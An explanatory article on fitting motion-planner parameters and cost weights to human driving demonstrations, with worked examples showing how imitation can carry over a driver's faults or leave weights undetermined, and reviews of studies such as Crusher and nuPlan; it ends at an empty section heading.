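# Tuning motion planners by imitation, and what it does to safety

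## What planner parameters are and how they are fitted to demonstrations

A motion planner is software that turns a goal and a picture of the surroundings into a path, or into a speed and steering command, for a machine such as a warehouse robot, a robot arm or a self-driving car. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters (some researchers call them hyperparameters), which engineers normally set by hand. They include how fast the machine may go, how much room it should leave around an obstacle, and how many seconds of delay it should accept to keep that room.

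Planner parameters can also be fitted by imitation. Someone records a person driving the robot, along with the sensor data, and a computer searches for parameters that make the planner drive the way the person did in this recording, called a demonstration. The method appeals to engineers because many more people can drive a robot than can tune one, and because it keeps the existing planner, including its collision checks. But the person may drive badly, and the fitted parameters may work badly in places where nobody recorded a demonstration.

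### Where the numbers enter

According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025), planning in a self-driving car usually has three layers. Route planning picks the roads. Behaviour planning decides whether to follow, change lane or yield. Trajectory planning then computes positions and speeds for the next few seconds.

A simple trajectory planner for small wheeled robots, the dynamic window approach (DWA), has all the usual kinds of parameter. Zheng (2017), in *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide*, explains the version that comes with ROS, a widely used software kit for robots. The planner samples pairs of forward and turning speed that the robot could reach in the next instant. It simulates each pair for a few seconds, which gives an arc across the floor. It throws away every arc that hits an obstacle, scores the others, sends the best pair to the wheels and starts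 again. The score is a cost, so lower is better:

cost = a × (distance from the arc's end to the planned path) + b × (distance from the arc's end to the local goal) + c × (highest obstacle cost along the arc)

The multipliers a, b and c are cost weights that set how much each aim counts against the others. Zheng used 32, 20 and 0.02 for one robot in simulation. The obstacle weight, 0.02, can be much smaller than the others because obstacle cost runs from 0 to 254, while the distances are in metres. At its maximum, the obstacle term adds about 5 points, as much as ending 16 cm off the path. A much higher obstacle weight makes the robot hesitate and get stuck.

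Besides cost weights, planner parameters include limits, safety margins and search settings. Limits include the top speed and the top turning rate, which Zheng advises setting below what the machine can physically do. Safety margins enlarge either the robot's outline or the obstacles on its map. Search settings determine how many speeds the planner samples, how many seconds ahead it simulates, and how finely it checks each arc for collisions.

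Search settings also affect how the robot drives. Zheng found that the robot has trouble with narrow doorways when the simulated horizon is two seconds or less, and that its arcs become long and inflexible at five seconds or more. In *APPLD*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) tuned eight DWA parameters from a demonstration: two speed limits, two sample counts, three cost weights and one margin. Their robot halts if no command arrives for a quarter of a second, which can happen when the sample counts are too high for the onboard computer to keep up.

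### Hard constraints and soft penalties

DWA treats obstacles in two ways. Discarding every arc that hits something is a hard constraint, a condition the planner may never break, whatever the cost of keeping it. The obstacle term in the score is a soft penalty, a price that the planner will pay if it gains enough elsewhere. Hu and colleagues write trajectory planning in general along the same lines:

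minimise Σ J(xᵢ, uᵢ), subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), bounds on xᵢ and uᵢ, and xᵢ in the collision-free space

Here xᵢ is the vehicle's state at step i, uᵢ is the control command, f is the vehicle's dynamics and J is the cost. The weights are part of J, so changing them does not change the constraints. This is the best reason to believe Xiao and colleagues' claim that tuning a classical planner preserves its safety.

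For cost weights, the argument holds only for what the hard constraint covers, which is collisions. A planner with an intact collision check may still pass uncomfortably close to a person. The argument is weaker for safety margins. The robot's footprint, which Zheng recommends drawing slightly larger than the real outline, is used in the hard check. But the inflation radius, which Xiao and colleagues describe as the physical safety margin around obstacles, controls a soft penalty. In Zheng's account, it sets the distance at which obstacle cost fades to zero. It is also one of the eight parameters that Xiao and colleagues' method tunes.

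A constraint that is hard in the problem statement can also become soft in the code. In *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Nonlinear MPC in Autonomous Agent Navigation*, Ortolani, Voss and colleagues (2026) tuned the planner of a four-legged robot. Their problem statement requires the distance d to any obstacle to stay above a minimum at every step. Their planner instead adds a penalty of W / (1 + exp(α(d − r))) for each nearby obstacle point. The penalty rises smoothly as the robot gets closer and reaches half its maximum at the safety radius r. It never exceeds W, so the penalty for coming too close is always finite. The tuning adjusts eleven parameters, including the height W, the steepness α and the radius r. Only the bounds on the robot's speed commands remain hard.

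### Tuning by hand, and tuning against a score

Each run on the robot or in a simulator tests one combination of parameter values. Eight parameters with five candidate values each give 390,625 combinations, and testing them all at a minute per run would take about nine months. Engineers therefore rely on experience, intuition and trial and error. Zheng warns that a newcomer "may try things randomly, and wastes a lot of time". The parameters also interact. For example, if the top speed is raised, the same number of samples has to cover a wider range. It also isn't obvious which parameters matter. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that three to five of a robot-arm controller's twelve parameters dominated its performance.

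Parameters that work well in one place may not suit another. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *APPL* that engineers usually assume one set will suit every part of an environment, from open halls to tight corridors, and that they discard the old set when they retune for a new site.

The search can be automated without demonstrations. If somebody can write down a score for a finished run, a computer can propose parameters, run the planner, read off the score and try again. This requires no knowledge of how the planner works. The most popular method is Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score from past trials and uses it to pick the next trial, balancing promising settings against unexplored ones. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used it on real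 hardware.

*HyperPlan* (Moll, Chamzas and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to two robots with arms, Fetch and Baxter, and let the search choose the planning algorithm as well as its settings. The planners look for a collision-free motion between two arm poses, for instance into a shelf, by trying random poses and linking them until the start connects to the goal. Each candidate tries to solve the same problem as many times as it can within a time budget. Its loss is the solve time that 70% of its runs stay under. If no run succeeds, the loss is the whole budget plus the squared distance by which the best attempt missed the goal, so the search can still tell which failed candidates came close. At each stage the search keeps the best third of the candidates, adds new ones that a statistical model proposes, and triples the budget.

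The group tuned on three problems of each type. For Fetch reaching into shelves, tuning cut the loss from 51.21 seconds with default settings to 1.21. The gain carried over well to seventeen other shelf problems, where the loss was 2.51 seconds, and to problems of other types, where it was 2.25. It carried over less well when the group redrew the original scenes as octomaps, the blocky three-dimensional grids that a robot's perception software typically produces. The tuned planner then needed 43.03 seconds, about 35 times as long as on the original version of the shelves, though the default needed 282.70. When the group tuned Baxter for planning and execution time together, four of the six resulting configurations timed out on at least one problem of an unfamiliar type, but the one tuned on a mixture of boxes, shelves and tables did not.

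Speed transferred poorly here. The settings that Moll and colleagues tuned govern how the search proceeds, and none of them relaxes the rule that a path must be free of collisions. Ortolani and colleagues have no such hard constraint, so they rely on their score to encourage obstacle avoidance. A run that reaches the goal earns 0.35 points plus up to 0.65 more, of which at most 0.2 is for obstacle avoidance. By their formula, spending a fifth of the run within 30 cm of an obstacle instead of well clear lowers the score by 0.02, apart from a small term for average clearance. Taking twice the reference time lowers it by 0.05. After 120 simulated trials, they report an average improvement of 38.9% in their evaluation metrics across simulated environments, one of which was not used in tuning, and a success rate of up to 90% on the real robot. The baseline was tuned by hand over a limited number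 of trials, so some of that gain may reflect more tuning effort.

Other scores put more emphasis on risk. *HPTune* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a planner's parameters using the predicted closing speed and distance to obstacles, and it also counts actions the planner considered but did not carry out. With every score, someone has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a near miss. Drivers make that trade-off all the time without writing it down, which is why learning it from them is attractive.

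### Four ways to fit a demonstration

Matching actions, also called behaviour cloning, means feeding the recorded sensor data to the planner and searching for the parameters that bring its commands closest to the person's. The search needs only the planner's outputs, so the planner can be treated as a black box.

The other common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the cost function that would explain the person's driving. One version looks for weights that give the person's path a lower cost than the alternatives, by as wide a margin as possible. The resulting weights depend on which alternative paths the engineer supplies.

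Another version picks the weights that make the recorded path as likely as possible. It assumes that people choose paths that score better on the planner's objective more often than paths that score worse, but don't always find the best one.

Differentiating through the planner means calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the planned path, then adjusting the weights to bring the path closer to the recorded one. Every operation in the planner has to allow this calculation. One training run can then adjust both the planner and a neural network that predicts what other road users will do.

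Fitted weights often perform better than hand-set ones. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) fitted weights by maximising the probability of human driving, and the results exceeded their experts' manual tuning. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compares one manual and two learned sets of weights for the same cost function. Both learned sets gave more human-like plans than the manual set, and maximising probability did only marginally better than maximising the margin. The fitting aims for human likeness, so we can infer little about safety from this result. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) reports fewer failures in simulated driving with learned weights, but cautions that these may not be the weights human drivers actually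 use, and so may not suit another planner.

### The obstacle-passing example

Weights can reproduce a driver's choices and still be wrong, even with only one weight and three options. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle at a clearance of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m, losing 0, 1 or 3 seconds respectively. The planner's cost is the seconds lost plus w divided by the clearance in metres.

| Scene | Clearance | Delay | Cost | With w = 1.5 | With w = 2 |
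|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.5 m | 0 s | 2w | 3 | 4 |
| Recorded | 1.0 m | 1 s | 1 + w | 2.5 | 3 |
| Recorded | 1.5 m | 3 s | 3 + w/1.5 | 4 | 4.33 |
| New | 0.25 m | 0 s | 4w | 6 | 8 |
| New | 1.0 m | 5 s | 5 + w | 6.5 | 7 |

Suppose the driver chooses 1.0 m. For the planner to choose 1.0 m over 0.5 m, w must exceed 1, and to choose it over 1.5 m, w must be below 6. Every value between 1 and 6 reproduces the driver's choice, so the recording narrows w only to that range.

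Now the car meets a narrower spot, where it can squeeze through at 0.25 m without delay or wait five seconds and pass at 1.0 m. With w = 1.5, squeezing through has a cost of 6 and waiting has a cost of 6.5, so the planner squeezes through. With w = 2, the costs are 8 and 7, so it waits. The choice switches at w = 5/3, well inside the range of values consistent with the demonstration.

Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. Parameters are identifiable if the demonstrations single out one set of them, rather than leaving several that fit equally well. Theorems give conditions under which this holds. Without such a guarantee, the choice among the sets that fit depends on the fitting method. Matching actions gives no reason to prefer w = 2 to w = 1.5, so the result can depend on where the search started. Maximising the margin gives w = 2.25, and maximising probability gives about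 3.1 if the chance of a choice falls off exponentially with its cost. The planners produced by these last two methods would both wait, which is reassuring, but that decision comes from the fitting method rather than the driver.

A different driver always passes at 0.5 m. That implies a w below 1, and for every such value the planner squeezes through the 0.25 m gap, because squeezing costs less than 4 and waiting costs at least 5. The exact weight is still unknown, but here it makes no difference. The planner has inherited a fault, a low regard for clearance, and has applied it to a gap half as wide as any the driver demonstrated. (Perhaps this driver would in fact refuse anything under 0.4 m. The formula has no way to express such a refusal.)

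The two dangers need different remedies. An undetermined weight requires a demonstration from a scene where the candidate values produce different plans. One recording of the careful driver waiting out the five seconds would raise the lower bound from 1 to 5/3 and resolve the ambiguity. More recordings of the other driver passing at 0.5 m would only confirm the fault, so fixing it requires a better driver or a hard minimum clearance that tuning cannot change.

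A hard minimum would stop the 0.25 m pass in both cases, but it can also make the planner too cautious in tight gaps. *Watch This* (2016), which learns cost functions from human driving, gives the example of a tight pair of bollards, where a conventional planner has to be conservative because it enlarges obstacles, while a human driver might simply go through. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* that badly adapted parameters can make a planner either unsafe or overly cautious.

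### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planner's output with a recording, without letting that output change what happens next. On the recorded pass, w = 1.5 and w = 2 both score perfectly. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive, in simulation or in reality, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Even a closed-loop test would distinguish the two weights only if it included a narrow gap.

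The narrow gap is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Both new places and the planner's own errors can cause it. A small steering mistake puts the car slightly off the line that the human took, where the training data is sparser, and the next mistake may be larger. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) show this happening to a neural network they trained to predict a human driver's path. In one scenario, the network follows the lane that the human chose, but its errors begin to compound within half a second of simulated driving, and it eventually leaves the road. A rule-based planner picks a different lane from the human, so its open-loop score is poor, but it stays on the road.

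The tests used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score measures how far the planned positions and headings depart from the human's over eight seconds. Its closed-loop scores reward progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping a safe time to collision. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the scenario's score to zero. In the closed-loop tests, the other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner. Perception is perfect in both versions, so even these tests are easier than driving on a real road.

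Dauner and colleagues also changed one parameter of the rule-based planner, its acceleration limit, from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared. The open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54. An engineer who tuned that parameter to match the human recordings would have chosen the setting that drove worse.

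## Parking-lot and off-road driving: cost weights from a few demonstrated paths

An engineer can compare a planner with a driver moment by moment, as nuPlan's open-loop score does, or over whole drives, by how far the car reversed, how sharply it turned and how close it came to obstacles. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) compared whole drives in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*. Their robotic car had to navigate a parking lot, and its cost function traded off curvature, smoothness, distance to obstacles and alignment with the lot's principal directions (roughly, the way its lanes run). An algorithm worked out the weights from a few trips that a driver demonstrated in one lot.

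The group then gave the planner the map of a test lot, with a starting point and a destination. They did this for three driving styles: a nice one, a sloppy one, and one in which the driver was willing to reverse. The sloppy style matters most for safety, because the algorithm cannot detect that it is sloppy.

### Matching feature totals

The method is apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced four years earlier. It assumes that the driver is minimising a weighted sum of known features, where a feature is anything the computer can measure along a path, such as metres driven in reverse. The basic algorithm has five steps:

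1. Add up each feature over the demonstrated drives and take the average.
2. Plan the same trips with arbitrary weights, and add up the features of the planned paths.
3. Find the weights that make the demonstrations look better than every plan so far, by as wide a margin as possible.
4. Plan again with those weights and add the result to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is close to zero.

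Suppose the driver reversed for 5 m and scored 3.0 on total curvature, and the planner ends up with 6 m and 2.5. The totals differ by 1 and 0.5. If no weight is larger than 1, the two drives differ in cost by at most 1.5, whatever the driver's weights are. In general:

|w·μ(planner) − w·μ(driver)| ≤ max|wᵢ| × Σ|μᵢ(planner) − μᵢ(driver)|

Here μ is the list of feature totals and w is the driver's unknown list of weights. This inequality lets Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance close to the expert's even if the algorithm never recovers the expert's cost function.

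So the identifiability problem does no harm as long as the totals match, but they may not match on a new trip, as the narrow gap in the obstacle-passing example showed.

The inequality also means that the planner can't do much worse or much better than the driver. If the driver reverses needlessly, so will the planner. To do better than the driver, the algorithm needs information that the demonstrations don't contain, for instance that reversing is always bad.

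More seriously, the promise covers only costs that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Suppose the feature is clearance in metres, added up over two obstacles. A driver who passes both at 1.0 m has a total of 2.0. A planner that passes one at 0.3 m and the other at 1.7 m also has a total of 2.0, so it matches the driver exactly on this feature. But if the real cost of a pass is 1 divided by the clearance, the driver's cost is 2 and the planner's is about 3.9. If no feature registers a danger, such as a child standing between parked cars, the planner learns nothing about that danger from a driver who slows down for it.

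### Maximum margin planning

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, also object that the 2004 algorithm outputs a random mixture of several plans. Such a mixture can match, on average, a driver who always reverses for 5 m by reversing for 10 m on half of its trips and not at all on the others.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, aimed instead for a single planner that reproduces the demonstrated path itself. They divided a map into cells and gave each cell a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as slope and vegetation. The cost of a path is the sum over its cells. Let D be the demonstrated path and P any other path with the same start and goal. The weights should then satisfy

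cost(D) ≤ cost(P) − L(P)

In the simplest version, L(P) is the number of cells on P that the demonstrator didn't visit. The more of these cells a path has, the more its cost must exceed that of the demonstrated path. Without L, the algorithm could satisfy every inequality by setting all the weights to zero.

There are far too many paths to check one by one. But if the path with the lowest value of cost(P) − L(P) satisfies the inequality, all the others do too, and an ordinary planner can find that path. It just has to run on a map that discounts every cell off the demonstrated path by one unit. The algorithm then compares the path it found with the demonstration and updates the weights:

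new w = old w + η × (features of the planned path − features of the demonstrated path − λ × old w)

The number η sets the step size, and the λ term keeps the weights small. The update raises the cost of terrain that the planner crosses more than the demonstrator did and lowers the cost of terrain that the demonstrator crossed more. Then the planner runs again on the new map.

Suppose a demonstrator drives along 12 cells of road instead of taking a shortcut across 6 cells of grass and 2 of those road cells. Both weights start at 1, η is 0.02, and we omit the λ term for simplicity.

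| Updates | Road weight | Grass weight | Cost of road route | Cost of shortcut | Shortcut minus L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 9.6 | 8.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 7.2 | 8.64 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.36 | 4.8 | 8.96 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 2.4 | 9.28 | 3.28 |

The planner takes the road after two updates, but the updates continue until the fourth, when it chooses the road even with the discount. By then the cost of a grass cell is 7.4 times that of a road cell. The demonstration implies only that the ratio is above 1.67, so the rest comes from the margin and the step size. This exaggeration errs on the side of caution if the demonstrator was avoiding something dangerous, but it increases the danger if the demonstrator was cutting through it.

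Ratliff and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the demonstrator. They trained the algorithm twice on one part of a satellite image, once with a single path that kept to the road and once with a single path that stayed among the trees for concealment. On another part of the image, the first planner followed the road and the second stayed among the trees.

They also trained a classifier to predict the demonstrator's next step directly, without a planner. It typically predicted 70% to 85% of steps correctly, but the paths it produced matched the demonstrator's poorly. In another comparison, a trainer labelled regions by hand as low, medium or high cost. Costs learned from these labels also did much worse than maximum margin planning, even though the trainer had already seen its cost maps.

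The method lets an engineer overrule the demonstrator. Ratliff and colleagues suggest adding constraints on the weights, for example that one kind of area must cost at least twice as much as another. Such constraints protect against a fault in the demonstrations only if someone anticipated it.

### Crusher

Silver and colleagues used the method on Crusher, an autonomous vehicle built for rough terrain, including ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Little of that terrain is clearly either an obstacle or free ground, so Crusher's planner uses a continuous cost for each patch. The costs determine, for example, how far the vehicle will drive through bushes to avoid a small ditch. They also have to be high enough at real obstacles for the vehicle to steer around them, so tuning them directly affects safety.

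Because a weighted sum was too simple for this job, Silver and colleagues used an extension that trains a small regression model in each round to distinguish terrain whose cost should rise from terrain whose cost should fall. The extension then multiplies the existing costs by an exponential of the model's output, which keeps every cost above zero.

They first applied it to maps made from satellite and aerial data, on which an expert drew example paths. At a test site of about 2 km², an engineer needed 40 minutes to set up a terrain classifier and 20 more to tune the costs by hand, while drawing the paths took 12 minutes. The learned map matched paths kept back for testing better than the hand-tuned map did, with a loss of 0.43 against 0.56 (0 would be a perfect match). When the algorithm used only the engineer's terrain classes, its loss was 0.52, so most of its advantage came from using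 the raw features.

Crusher drove more than 600 km under its sponsor's supervision with learned maps of this kind. In two comparisons, it drove the same course once with the learned map and once with a hand-tuned one. With the learned map it drove slightly further, about 6 km in each case, but its total cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. The highest cost at any single spot fell from 264.5 to 23.6 on the first course and from 517.9 to 100.2 on the second. These costs were computed from the vehicle's onboard sensor data with a separate hand-tuned cost function, so the learned map was not used to score its own routes. However, the comparison covers only two courses, with one run per map on each. On the second course, the highest cost with no map at all was 224.9, less than half that with the hand-tuned map.

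The second application was the onboard cost function itself. Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 recorded changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. The learned replacement needed about 3 km of demonstrations, which three operators drove by remote control in a few hours altogether.

Crusher has two planners. A long-range planner finds a route to the goal without accounting for how the vehicle can turn, and a local planner chooses from a limited set of manoeuvres the vehicle can carry out. Silver and colleagues learned costs through each planner, then through the local planner again after replacing each demonstrated movement with a similar manoeuvre from that planner's set. They compared the three results with the hand-tuned function over more than 150 km. The last column is calculated from their averages.

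| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed | Safety stops per trial | Stops in 295 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 m/s | 0.027 | 8 |
| Learned through the long-range planner | 3.34 m/s | 0.054 | 16 |
| Learned through the local planner | 3.28 m/s | 0.034 | 10 |
| Local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 m/s | 0.030 | 9 |

The costs learned through the long-range planner led to twice as many emergency stops for safety, a statistically significant difference. All three learned functions came from the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations don't explain it. The long-range planner can swerve around an obstacle with almost no increase in total cost, so a moderate obstacle cost is enough to reproduce the operator's path. The local planner has fewer ways around an obstacle, and with the same moderate cost it sometimes kept going toward it. The safety of fitted costs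 therefore depends on the planner that uses them.

Silver and colleagues report that the best learned version seems as safe as the hand-tuned function, at a higher speed. That may be right, but the comparison rests on 9 stops against 8, and counts this small could easily hide a real 50% increase in stops.

### Demonstrations that contradict each other

Maximum margin planning assumes that some cost function makes the demonstrated path the best one, but often no cost function fits human driving. Maximum-entropy fitting allows for this by treating the driver's choices as partly random. Silver and colleagues kept the maximum-margin approach and added three fixes.

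Sometimes an operator goes left around a large obstacle when going right would have been slightly shorter. If both routes cross the same grass, no positive cost for grass can give the longer route a lower total cost, so the updates keep pushing the cost of grass down. The fix is to give equal total influence to the cells that should become more expensive and the cells that should become less expensive. This made little difference in tests with computer-generated paths, which were optimal by construction, but it helped a great deal with paths that experts had drawn. This suggests that such detours are common.

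Operators also steer imprecisely. In one example, two demonstrated paths ran slightly too close to some trees, which kept the cost of trees too low for the planner to reproduce one of the two. Silver and colleagues therefore let the algorithm replace each demonstration with the lowest-cost path in a narrow corridor around it. The average cost of trees then tripled. Too wide a corridor removes information the planner needs, so they chose the width by testing on held-out demonstrations.

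The third problem is that operators sometimes choose a route without knowing what lies ahead. If an operator drives into a dead end and turns around, the recording makes the detour look planned. To find such moments, the algorithm fits a cost function to that drive alone, then drops the moments that fit it exceptionally badly. Dropping about 10% of one drive slightly improved the match with other demonstrations.

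All three repairs address inconsistency, and the third can detect nothing else. An operator who always drives too fast for the ground or too near the edge produces no outliers. The corridor might move such a path slightly, but only towards what the current costs already favour.

### Weights that change with the scene

Crusher used the same onboard cost function everywhere. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Motion planning for off-road autonomous driving based on human-like cognition* that fixed weights are optimal only in particular surroundings, and their planner recomputes its weights as the vehicle drives. They tested it on a tracked vehicle in a desert at up to 30 km/h.

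They recorded five hours of human driving and trained a neural network to predict, from maps of the terrain, the path a human would take over the next six seconds. The planner has its own set of candidate trajectories that the vehicle can physically follow. Each candidate k has a cost fₖ, a weighted sum of height change, roughness, deviation from the reference route and lack of smoothness. An optimiser looks for the weights that minimise

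Σ P(k) × d(k), where P(k) = exp(−fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ)

Here d(k) is the average distance between candidate k and the predicted human path, so good weights give a high probability to candidates close to that path. The optimiser sums this over several consecutive moments so a single odd prediction doesn't change the weights too much. The network and optimiser together take about 145 milliseconds, during which the planner keeps using the latest weights available.

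In six scenes, the optimiser divided the total weight among the four costs as follows, rounded to whole percentages:

| Scene | Height change | Roughness | Deviation from route | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 18% | 38% | 17% | 27% |
| Ramp | 88% | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| Intersection | 24% | 54% | 11% | 10% |
| Long curve | 1% | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Undulating road | 85% | 7% | 1% | 7% |
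| Rough road | 18% | 80% | 1% | 1% |

The long curve is the best example of why changing weights helps. The road there is well above the ground on both sides. With the weights from the intersection, the planner picks a trajectory very close to the edge, where the vehicle could roll over, but it stays nearer the middle with the weights for the curve.

The overall figures are less informative than they look. Wang and colleagues counted how often their adaptive planner found the best trajectory when compared with planners using fixed weights from other scenes. It did so, alone or tied, in 349 of 350 tests on the ramp and 163 of 168 at the intersection. But the best trajectory on the ramp is the one with the smallest change in height, and the adaptive planner puts 88% of its weight on height there. The straight-road planner puts only 18% on height, so it could hardly win. The fixed-weight planners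 also produced their trajectories offline from recorded maps, so nobody drove them and there are no takeovers to compare.

None of the four cost terms measures the distance to an obstacle. Obstacles affect the cost only indirectly, through the predicted human path and any height and roughness they add to the map. This may be acceptable in a desert with few obstacles.

The adaptive weights also depend on the accuracy of the network's predictions, which Wang and colleagues tested on moments from the same five hours of driving that supplied the training data. It therefore isn't clear how well the network would predict on unfamiliar ground. If it wrongly predicted a path typical of a smooth long curve while the vehicle was on rough ground, the optimiser could put only about 2% of the weight on roughness, instead of the 80% it chose for the rough road.

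## Copying a driver's style, including its faults

If a driver passes one parked van at 1.0 m and an identical one at 0.5 m, no weights can rank each choice above all its alternatives. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can still use both recordings, because it only has to find the weights that make them most probable.

The method suits recordings of ordinary people in traffic because it tolerates inconsistency, and researchers have used it to learn separate weights for individual drivers. But ordinary people also follow too closely, speed and roll through stop signs, and the method treats these habits the same as any other preference.

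### Maximum-entropy fitting

The method gives every candidate path a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

P(path) = exp(−w·f) / Z

Here f is the list of the path's features, w is the list of weights, and w·f is the path's cost. Z is the sum of exp(−w·f) over all candidate paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path whose cost is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times less probable.

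In the obstacle-passing example, the cost was the delay in seconds plus w divided by the clearance. The delay has a fixed weight of 1, so the computer only has to fit w, whose feature is 1 divided by the clearance. With w = 2, the three options have these probabilities:

| Clearance | Feature | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.018 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 m | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.050 | 0.61 |
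| 1.5 m | 0.67 | 4.33 | 0.013 | 0.16 |

The driver chose 1.0 m. To find out whether w should rise or fall, the computer differentiates the logarithm of that choice's probability, which is −w·f(driver) − log Z when every weight is in w. The first term contributes minus the driver's features. The second contributes the average features of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Therefore:

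gradient = expected features under the model − features of the driver's path

The feature averages about 1.17 under the model, and the driver's value is 1, so the gradient is about +0.17. The model passes too close too often, and w rises. The updates stop at about w = 3.1, where the average is 1. The driver's choice then has a probability of 67%, against 25% for the wider pass and 8% for the closer one. (A car with these weights need not drive at random. It can take the cheapest path every time.)

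When the gradient is zero, the model and the driver have the same average features, which is also the goal of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Many distributions over paths can meet that condition. The exponential one has the highest entropy, so it spreads probability as widely as possible while still matching the driver's averages.

A bad driver, such as the one who always passes at 0.5 m, can cause more trouble here than in the original example. Any w below 1 makes the planner copy this choice, but the fitting keeps lowering w. The driver's feature value, 2, is the highest of the three, so the model's average stays below it whatever w is, and the gradient is always negative. The weight eventually falls below zero, and the planner is then rewarded for driving close to things. A penalty on large weights would limit the fall, but it wouldn't keep w above zero.

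The list of candidates causes the problem. If it also includes a pass at 0.25 m without delay, which the driver could have chosen but didn't, the fit settles at about w = 0.5. The planner then no longer prefers a close pass for its own sake. It still copies the driver's fault in the narrow spot, because squeezing through has a cost of 2 and waiting has a cost of 5.5.

### Personal weights and general weights

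Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, used maximum-entropy fitting to learn each driver's cost weights. A car has infinitely many possible paths, so a computer can't calculate the normalizing constant Z by listing them. Kuderer and colleagues instead planned the single best path under the current weights, as a smooth curve called a spline, and used its features in place of the average over all paths.

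With only three options, this shortcut would stop too early. At w = 2, the best option is already the driver's, so the difference in features is zero and w doesn't change. w would also stay at 1.5, the value that sends the car through the narrow gap. The problem is milder with smooth curves, because the best curve usually shifts a little whenever a weight changes.

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to assuming a single best path, because people drive imperfectly and several paths may be equally good. They compare about thirty candidate paths. Each candidate keeps to the lane or moves one lane left or right, and ends within 5 m/s of the current speed. They simulate each candidate for five seconds, and the cars behind it brake if it cuts in too close. Motional's DriveIRL, a planner tested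 in Las Vegas, also scores a list of candidates.

The cost has eight features: speed, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), risk in front, risk behind, collisions, and the braking that the manoeuvre forces on other cars. Risk in front is exp(−t), where t is the gap to the car ahead in seconds, so it is 0.14 at two seconds and 0.61 at half a second. If a driver habitually follows half a second behind the car ahead when there is room to drop back, the fit will tend to give this risk a low weight.

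Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight by hand at a penalty of 10, because this made the models more accurate than learning it did. Learning it is awkward because the driver's collision feature is zero in a recording without a crash, so the gradient keeps pushing the penalty up as long as any candidate crashes. The final value then depends mostly on when the training stops and how strongly it discourages large weights. Even the fixed value is a soft penalty. Huang and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, so a collision adds at most 10 points to the cost.

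They tested the method on recordings of morning traffic on 640 m of US Highway 101. They picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and cut each vehicle's drive into 50 clips of five seconds. For each vehicle, they fitted personal weights to 35 clips and tested them on the other 15. For comparison, they fitted one general set of weights to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. The error is the distance between the predicted and the actual position after five seconds, counting only the closest of the model's three most probable paths.

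| Weights | Training clips | Test clips | Test clips with forecast traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1.57 m | 2.07 m | 2.32 m |
| General | 2.23 m | 2.68 m | 2.72 m |

In the first two columns, the surrounding cars follow their recorded movements unless the simulated car makes them brake. In the last column, the model has to forecast what they will do, as it would on a real road. Personal weights matched the driver better throughout, but forecasting reduced their advantage on the test clips from 0.62 m to 0.41 m, while barely affecting the general weights. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the risk features, which have high weights for most individuals and depend on where the other cars will be.

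The test-clip results are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, but fifty five-second clips total 250 seconds, so the clips must overlap heavily. Most test clips probably share several seconds with a training clip from the same drive. The general weights were not trained on any overlapping clips for vehicles outside their training set, so part of the personal weights' advantage may come from training on the same traffic rather than from capturing the driver's style. The comparison with a standard traffic-simulation model, which had an error of 4.50 m, also favours the learned models, because they made three predictions per clip and the standard model made only one.

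These were open-loop tests of resemblance. A model that tailgates exactly as its driver does gets a perfect score.

### What passengers want

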